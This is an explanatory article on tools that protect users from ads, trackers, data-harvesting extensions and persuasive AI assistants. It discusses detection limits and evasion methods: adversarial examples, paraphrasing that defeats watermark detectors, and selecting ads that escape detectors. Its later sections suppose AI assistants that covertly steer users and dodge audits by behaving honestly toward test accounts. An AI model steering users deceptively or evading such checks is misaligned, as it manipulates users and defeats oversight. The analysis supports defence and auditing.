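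Urban Cyber Security had disclosed part of this. It mentioned "ChatAI communication" on its consent screen, and it said in its privacy policy that it disclosed prompts for "marketing analytics purposes" and shared browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker. But on the consent screen it presented the monitoring as protection, and people who had installed the extension before the change never saw the new wording.

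The extension disappeared from the Chrome store after Koi's report but initially stayed in Microsoft's, according to Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy*. TechRadar's *Urban VPN under legal scrutiny* reported in November 2026 that lawyers were investigating possible claims by Californian users. Antipov (2026) reports in *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном* that a proposed class action followed on 3 December. The company denies collecting conversations covertly, and it is not publicly known how much it passed on to others.

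Ratings and badges are a poor guide to which extensions are safe. Urban VPN Proxy had 4.7 stars and a "Featured" badge, which Google gives only after a review. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) describes another extension with the badge, a chatbot tool with 600,000 downloads that secretly collected conversations.

DomainTools' *Deceptive Browser Extensions within the Google Store* (2025) shows how a developer can inflate ratings. It examined a group of extensions, probably by one author, that asked users for a rating. Those who gave four or five stars were sent to the Chrome store's public review page, and those who gave three or fewer were sent to a private form. One extension, which falsely used the DeepSeek name, also sent the whole conversation to the author's server with each new message. These extensions didn't claim to protect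 anyone, but a dishonest detector could inflate its ratings in the same way.

### Acceptable Ads

Adblock Plus belongs to eyeo, a German company that earns money by letting some ads through. Under its Acceptable Ads programme, Adblock Plus by default shows ads that meet rules on size, placement and format. Only companies that gain more than 10 million extra ad views a month pay, and their fee is a percentage of the extra revenue. Adblock Plus has said that 90% of participants pay nothing. Fortune (2016) reported that Google and Amazon were paying large, undisclosed sums.

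Eyeo earns more when its product lets more ads through, although people install it to see fewer. In 2022 eyeo also bought Blockthrough, a company that helps publishers recover revenue lost to ad blocking. A committee with representatives of users, businesses and experts oversees the Acceptable Ads programme, according to eyeo's *Acceptable Ads by the Numbers*.

The programme has a reasonable defence, since websites need income and a small static ad is less annoying than a video that plays automatically. But its rules mainly cover how ads look, so an unobtrusive ad can still promote a scam.

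For *Sheep's clothing, wolfish impact* (2025), Roongta, Jose and colleagues collected ads in the United States and Germany with and without Adblock Plus, using profiles of adults and minors. They used an AI model to classify ads as problematic if they were deceptive, annoying or unsuitable for their audience. The model agreed well with human judges, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

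| Profiles | Problematic share of ads, no blocker | Problematic share of ads, Adblock Plus |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | 40% |
| Germany | 34% | 39% |
| Adults | 35% | 44% |
| Minors | 26% | 47% |

All the differences except the German one were statistically significant. Roongta and colleagues suggest that ad companies may have less tracking data on these users, or may target privacy-conscious people differently. The figures are shares of the ads that appeared, so someone who sees far fewer ads with Adblock Plus may still see fewer problematic ads in total.

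### Browsers and stores with their own interests

Google sells ads, makes Chrome and runs the store where Chrome users get their blockers. It also offers an AI assistant that a persuasion detector would have to check. Apple sells tracking tags and doesn't let AirGuard search for them in the background on an iPhone. Each company sets the limits for tools that check its own products, though this doesn't prove that either restricts protective tools for commercial reasons.

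Store rules can also protect users. *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (Walton, 2026) announced that from 1 August 2026 extensions may collect only data that is strictly necessary for their stated purpose, and must tell users if they change how they handle data. But Koi points out that Google already banned selling user data to data brokers when it was featuring Urban VPN Proxy. The developer of a persuasion detector could also truthfully say that the tool needs every conversation, and Google can't see what happens to those conversations on the developer's server.

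The same update bans extensions designed to get around an AI service's "usage restrictions". The operator of an AI assistant might try to use this rule against a tool that records and compares the assistant's replies, although Walton doesn't mention such tools.

### Who pays for protection?

Advertisers have been one of the most durable sources of funding. Adblock Plus first considered asking for tiny donations, according to MIT Technology Review (2015). It received some donations, but BetaNews' *Adblock Plus updates Acceptable Ads and reveals how it makes money* quotes the company as saying licence fees were its main income. Acceptable Ads has since grown to more than 400 million users.

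Donations can sustain these tools if an established organisation raises them. EFF, which depends heavily on donations, still maintains Privacy Badger, while TrueMedia.org relied on one donor and closed its deepfake detector within a year.

Selling a tool can bring in money quickly. Fortune (2015) reported that a paid blocker called Purify earned $150,000 in a week. It also reported that the developer of Peace, another popular blocker, withdrew it because he felt guilty. But a one-time payment doesn't cover years of updates to filter lists. Subscriptions are better suited to funding those updates, provided enough people keep paying.

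Research grants and university salaries have paid for tools such as AirGuard, but researchers advance their careers more by producing new findings than by maintaining tools. Tools that depend on a platform's data can also fail when they lose access to it. Botometer offered live checks for nine years, until Twitter started charging for access.

Platforms can pay for protective features out of their other income, so these features rarely run short of money. They can still perform poorly, as Google Play Protect did when it came last in the 2025 stalkerware test. A platform can also drop a feature that no longer suits it.

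### Who uses these tools?

eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026) estimates that 1.1 billion people, about 30% of internet users, were using an ad blocker in late 2025. Rates ranged from 9% in Ghana to 41% in Indonesia, with 33% in the United States and 27% in the United Kingdom. These are a blocking company's own estimates, and others differ. Roongta and colleagues cite one of about 40% for 2024.

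Other protective tools, such as AirGuard and the Price $heriff, reach far fewer people than ad blockers do. Ad blockers have an advantage because their users notice the benefit on almost every page, whereas a persuasion detector that worked well might go weeks without showing an alert.

Defaults matter even to people who choose to install a blocker. According to eyeo, 96% of users whose blocker includes Acceptable Ads leave it on, though the same report also gives an opt-out rate of 6%. Many of these users may not know the setting exists, so the figure doesn't show that they like the programme. Roongta and colleagues cite a study of Chrome store reviews in which 139 of 150 comments on Acceptable Ads were negative, but people annoyed by a feature are more likely to write about it.

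The report also finds that ad-block users tend to be younger, better educated and richer than internet users overall. Protection that people have to seek out may therefore miss many of those who need it most, while protection that is on by default reaches everyone who uses the product. The number of people using blockers in higher-income countries has fallen by 14% since 2023. This decline may not mean less protection, because more browsers there now block ads by default and eyeo counts only people who took action to get a blocker.

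### What would make a tool easier to trust?

Processing conversations on the user's device keeps them off the developer's servers, but it usually makes detection somewhat less accurate because phones can run only smaller models. In Heineking and colleagues' test, the simplest ad detector missed more than half of the covert ads. The developer also receives no examples of new tactics from real conversations unless users choose to share them, as some AirGuard users do.

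Users still need to know that nothing leaves the device. Urban VPN's script also ran in the user's browser, but it sent the conversations elsewhere. A phone or browser could prevent this by running a detector without internet access and installing its updates separately.

Publishing a tool's code helps expose hidden data collection only if someone inspects it. Anyone can download a browser extension and inspect its files, yet five months passed between Urban VPN's update and Koi's report. Inspection sometimes finds hidden code before it does any harm. ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension* (2026) reports that a security company found hidden code for collecting browsing history in an extension with over 1.6 million installations. The code was switched off, and there was no evidence that it had sent any data.

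People can't learn about a company's business deals by reading its tool's code. For example, anyone can read the published code of Adblock Plus and see that it lets some ads through, but not how much Google pays for this.

Independent tests would be more useful if they also covered what a tool does with its users' data. Most of the security product tests described so far measured only what the tools detected. Avast did well in the 2025 stalkerware test, but a similar test in 2018 would have revealed nothing about Jumpshot. Testers would also have to retest tools after updates, since an update made Urban VPN Proxy harmful.

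A legal duty of loyalty would go further than disclosure rules. The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed in 2021 that companies should have to act in the best interests of the people who trust them with their data. Under this duty, a company couldn't excuse selling users' conversations by pointing to a sentence in its privacy policy.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC during the Avast case, and David Pozen criticised a similar idea in 2019. They argued that a company that depends on advertising revenue can't be loyal to users while its directors also owe loyalty to shareholders. This objection is weaker for a company paid only to protect its users, but it applies strongly to eyeo. A duty of loyalty also wouldn't uncover abuse by itself. The FTC acted against Avast four years after Jumpshot closed.

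### When the detector does the persuading

A persuasion detector could keep every conversation private and still steer its user by withholding some warnings. If a warden as effective as the one Wachowiak and colleagues tested stayed silent about one seller's assistant but warned people about its competitors, the favoured seller could steer customers as often as before, while its rivals would succeed less than half as often. Every warning could be correct, and the user would have no way to notice the missing ones.

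A developer could charge companies for a place on a list of acceptable persuaders that its tool would not flag, much as eyeo charges for Acceptable Ads. Nothing suggests that any existing persuasion detector does this.

Bias can also be unintentional. People disagree about what counts as manipulation, so the developer has to choose a definition. If the people labelling the training examples are quicker to object to one party's appeals to fear, the detector may warn more often about that party. Even the warden in the experiment, which wasn't built to sell a product, put some people off good investment advice.

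Users may follow a biased detector without noticing the bias. The barking dog's alerts didn't make people noticeably better at spotting manipulation themselves, so they are poorly prepared to judge when a detector is wrong.

A detector is easier to check if it quotes the suspicious passage and includes a question the user can answer elsewhere, such as whether an airline owes them a refund. This is safer than telling them which option to choose. But the detector still selects which passages to quote, and its explanation is also meant to change what the user believes.

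Outsiders can test a detector for favouritism without seeing its code. They can run the same conversations through it twice, changing only the name of the company or political party, and compare the number of warnings. Reliably telling a 20% warning rate from a 30% one might take up to about 300 conversations under each name, which is easy for a testing lab but far more than most users could manage.

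## What decides who wins these contests?

The side that can easily change its method after seeing what the other side has done usually wins. Users do best when their opponent has to go through something the users control, such as a browser, or can't succeed without leaving a recognisable sign. Users get little of either advantage from a single conversation with a persuasive AI, but they get more from thousands of conversations pooled together.

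### The argument that ad blockers should win

*The Future of Ad Blocking* (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) argued that users had better prospects than the endless contest between ad blockers and websites that many people expected, because users control the browser and the law requires ads to be recognisable.

An ad blocker has more power in the browser than a web page's code does, so it can rewrite the page without the page being able to switch it off. Researchers used this to build a blocker that conceals itself. It covers each ad with a blank box, and when the page's code checks what is on the screen, the blocker alters the result to leave out the boxes. They tried it on 50 sites that check for ad blockers, and none detected it. A website can still disguise its ads or the code that checks for blockers.

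American and European rules require ads to be recognisable to human readers. A website can defeat a filter list by moving an ad to a new address or renaming parts of the page, but it must still show people a label such as "Sponsored". Storey and colleagues therefore proposed "perceptual" ad blocking, which ignores the page's code and looks for what a person would see. Their prototype recognised all 50 Facebook ads in a test, when Adblock Plus couldn't block ads in Facebook's news feed. On news sites it found 208 of 212 ads that carried AdChoices, the industry's icon for targeted ads, and raised three false alarms.

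Perceptual blocking should also take less work to maintain. In 2015 the volunteers behind EasyList made about 660 updates a month, and that work grows with the number of sites and advertising scripts. A perceptual blocker needs new code only when advertisers adopt a new kind of label.

Storey and colleagues recognised that their argument assumes users can fully control their browser, which is less realistic on phones or when the browser's maker depends on advertising. It also assumes that advertisers obey the law, but 37 of the 173 news-site ads in the study had no disclosure. Perceptual blocking also doesn't stop trackers, which people never see.

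### Fooling a blocker that looks at the page

Software can miss an ad that is obvious to a person. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) tested seven programs that recognise ads or ad labels by their appearance, two of them from Storey's prototype. Changes that people would hardly notice fooled all seven, with success rates of 95–100%.

Most of the attacks used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a particular model. The attacker works out how each pixel affects the model's confidence that the image shows an ad, nudges the pixels to lower that confidence, and repeats. One program was even easier to fool because it stopped recognising the AdChoices icon when the researchers added up to three transparent rows and columns of pixels.

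Another program searched screenshots of whole pages for ads. Researchers made a single, nearly transparent pattern that a publisher could lay over any page, and it hid every ad from the program in a test set of 20 screenshots from news sites. Readers could still see the ads and their labels, so the publisher would not be breaking disclosure rules, which make ads recognisable to people but not necessarily to software.

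Tramèr and colleagues argue that an ad blocker is in an unusually weak position. Its code is on users' computers, so an advertiser can download it and prepare an attack at leisure. The blocker has to judge each page as it loads, without missing ads or removing genuine content. Retraining it on the latest attack takes its developers more resources than the advertiser needs to make a new one. The researchers contrast this with CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that some websites ask visitors to read. Software can often solve CAPTCHAs, partly because the people who design them can't see the program they are trying to fool.

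An opponent can also cause false alarms on purpose, which turns a blocker's control over the page against its user. In one demonstration, a Facebook user posted an altered image that made a blocker hide someone else's post. Facebook had also hidden fake "Sponsored" labels in ordinary posts so that blockers would remove them.

The programs in these tests are old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But the advertiser's main advantage is that it can study the blocker before acting, whichever model the blocker uses.

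### Testing against a public detector

Anyone who can run a detector can test their own work against it before release. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, describe how detection becomes easier to evade as it becomes more accessible, and they found no best way to resolve this. The problem is especially awkward for end-user tools, because they have to be accessible to be useful.

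*TeamCMU at Touché* measured how much an advertiser gains by testing ads against a detector first. When a language model wrote ads into AI answers without this testing, the team's best detector caught about 92% of them. The researchers then had the model write ten versions of each answer and kept the one that the detector scored as least like an ad, which lowered the detection rate to 50%.

This method requires no knowledge of how the detector works. If each version had an independent 8% chance of escaping, at least one of the ten would escape 57% of the time, so repetition alone is enough to explain the drop. The team also trained a model on versions that scored low. That model needed only one attempt per answer, and the detector caught 62% of its ads.

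Keeping a detector secret may help. The team's other detectors caught at most 54% of the ads chosen to escape the best one, but those detectors shared much of their training data. When the team entered the same system in a competition, the organisers' detector, which entrants couldn't see, caught 86% of the ads. The two tests used different answers, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much secrecy helps.

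A company can keep its detector on its own servers and limit how many checks each person makes, as Google does with SynthID Detector. But an advertiser who needs only ten checks per ad may stay under the limit, and can open several accounts to get more. A detector that runs on the user's own device is better for privacy but gives an opponent unlimited attempts.

Users could run several detectors at once, since Heineking and colleagues found that different ad detectors often miss different ads. Even the two detectors whose misses overlapped most both missed only 45% of the ads that either one missed. But several detectors together raise more false alarms, and an advertiser can test its ads against all of them. Some of Tramèr and colleagues' altered icons fooled two programs, although the researchers had designed them to fool only one.

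Detectors can improve too. The Carnegie Mellon team's first detector was about 98% accurate on ads like those in its training data, but it caught only 35% of the ads their model wrote. The best detector reached 92% after training on harder examples, including subtle ads and neutral product descriptions. The researchers did not report retraining it on the ads it missed, so their results cover only one round of what could be many.

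### How much one text can reveal

Even a detector that no opponent has studied faces a mathematical limit. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives this limit from the total variation distance (TV), which measures how much two sources of text differ. TV is half the sum, over every possible text, of the absolute difference between the two sources' probabilities of producing it. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

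The share of real cases a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of real cases and harmless texts. If TV is 0.2 and the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, it can catch at most 21% of the real cases.

The limit on AUROC follows from this. Plot the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under the curve. The best curve that TV allows starts at a height of TV, rises in step with the false positive rate until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. The area under it gives the limit:

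AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, this is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The table shows the limits for other values.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.52 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to become harder as language models learn to write more like people. Their evidence is thin. They found that larger models came closer to the text they imitated, but tested only artificial data and versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. There are far too many possible texts to calculate TV for real prose, but Pangram's results imply that it was still high in 2025.

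An opponent can also deliberately reduce the difference. The same researchers used a program to paraphrase watermarked text several times, which cut the detection rate from 99.3% to as little as 9.7%, with false positives held at 1%. Five rounds took about 36 seconds per passage. Human raters judged that about 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well.

### Why many texts reveal more

The limit applies to a detector given only one text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector often has more to work with, such as all the posts from a social media account. As long as the two sources differ at all, the TV between two large batches of text approaches 1 as the batches grow, and the limit on AUROC rises with it. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) also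 argues that the original result is too pessimistic because it doesn't account for how many texts are available and how long they are.

The number of texts a detector needs is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the sources. If that distance halves, the detector needs about four times as many texts.

In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one, and its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. That gain is surprisingly large, because if the classifier's scores followed bell curves, a second, equally informative text would raise its AUROC only to about 0.81. The experiment is therefore better evidence that extra texts help than of how much they help.

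The 1/TV² rule assumes the texts are independent. Related texts repeat some of the same information, so a detector needs more of them. Twenty replies from one conversation therefore give it less evidence than twenty replies to different people.

Each side of this debate is right about its own case, because the limit applies fully to someone who receives a single message but may not apply fully to an investigator with thousands. Both results also describe an ideal detector that uses the exact probability of each source producing any given text, and no real detector has those probabilities.

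### Applying this to persuasion

Sadasivan and colleagues' limit holds for any two sources of text, so it also applies to telling an AI assistant with a hidden goal from the same assistant without one. Some proposed advertising systems would keep the two assistants' outputs similar. Heineking and colleagues describe one in which advertisers influence the wording of the whole answer, but only up to a set distance from what the model would normally write. The cap is meant to protect users' interests, but it would also restrict how much a detector could learn from one answer.

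TV limits the persuader as well. If the TV between the steered and honest replies a customer might receive is 0.2, steering can change that customer's chance of accepting a voucher by at most 20 percentage points, because steering can affect the decision only through the replies. Steering that has a large effect on someone must therefore leave evidence that an ideal detector could find.

With a total variation distance of 0.02, the best possible detector would have an AUROC of only 0.52 on a single conversation, hardly better than guessing. But the assistant could still change up to 20,000 decisions among a million customers.

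Pooling conversations from different users makes such steering visible. Suppose an honest assistant recommends a certain hotel in 50% of similar conversations, and a steered one does so in 70%. A user can learn almost nothing from one recommendation. With 200 conversations, a detector could raise an alarm if at least 120 included the recommendation. It would catch the steered assistant 99.9% of the time and wrongly flag the honest one only 0.3% of the time. If steering raised the share to just 52%, the detector would need about 20,000 conversations to do as well. Volunteers or an auditor might collect that many, but one user could not.

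Detection also requires knowing that an honest assistant would recommend the hotel half the time, which requires a trustworthy assistant for comparison. An operator could evade detection by promoting a different hotel each week, so that no sample grows large enough, or by behaving honestly towards accounts that look like tests. A pooled result shows that the assistant steers people in general, but not whether it steered a particular user.

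### What favours each side

The side that moves last has an advantage, as companies did once people had posted photos cloaked with Fawkes. In a conversation with an AI assistant, the user can move last by saving a reply. The operator can't change the saved copy, and someone can check it later with a better detector. The result might support a complaint or a regulator's case, but it comes too late to help with a decision the user has already made.

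How easily each side can change its methods matters just as much. CNAME cloaking let a site disguise a tracker by adding one DNS record, and paraphrasing a text takes seconds. Storey and colleagues found 40 different ways of checking for ad blockers on 50 sites, and a blocker that tried to disable them would need a separate fix for each. Sharing the work saves defenders effort, since one correction to a filter list protects everyone who uses it. Disguise can also make the other side less persuasive. In the book-buying experiments, the AI sold far fewer sponsored books when it hid its intent.

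Users gain a lasting advantage when their opponent has to pass through a chokepoint. Tracking tags need nearby phones to pick up their signals, which made a shared alert standard possible. Scammers eventually have to ask for something valuable. Websites have to send their pages to a browser, but users benefit only if the browser's maker lets their tools work there. When an AI assistant runs inside a company's own app, its replies may never pass through software the user can modify.

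The law can create a recognisable sign where none would otherwise exist. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks suggest that it should require both a label that people can see and one in a standard form that software can read reliably. Such rules work best on companies with a reputation and assets to lose, but scammers will ignore them.

Protective tools also have to be legal. Storey and colleagues examined the main claims American publishers might bring against ad-blocker developers and concluded that most would probably fail. Blocking an ad doesn't copy a protected work, for example, and a pop-up that hides an article is too trivial a barrier to count as copy protection. Their analysis doesn't settle whether an AI company could stop a tool that collects its assistant's replies. A company can also close a researcher's account without going to court, as Facebook did.

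Finally, some opponents are easier to detect because they can't work without a recognisable feature. A tracker has to identify the same browser again, and an ad has to identify what it is selling. A shopping assistant has to name the product it is promoting, so people who pool their conversations can count how often it does. A chatbot used to change someone's political views has no such constraint, because it can succeed with true statements that an honest assistant might also make.
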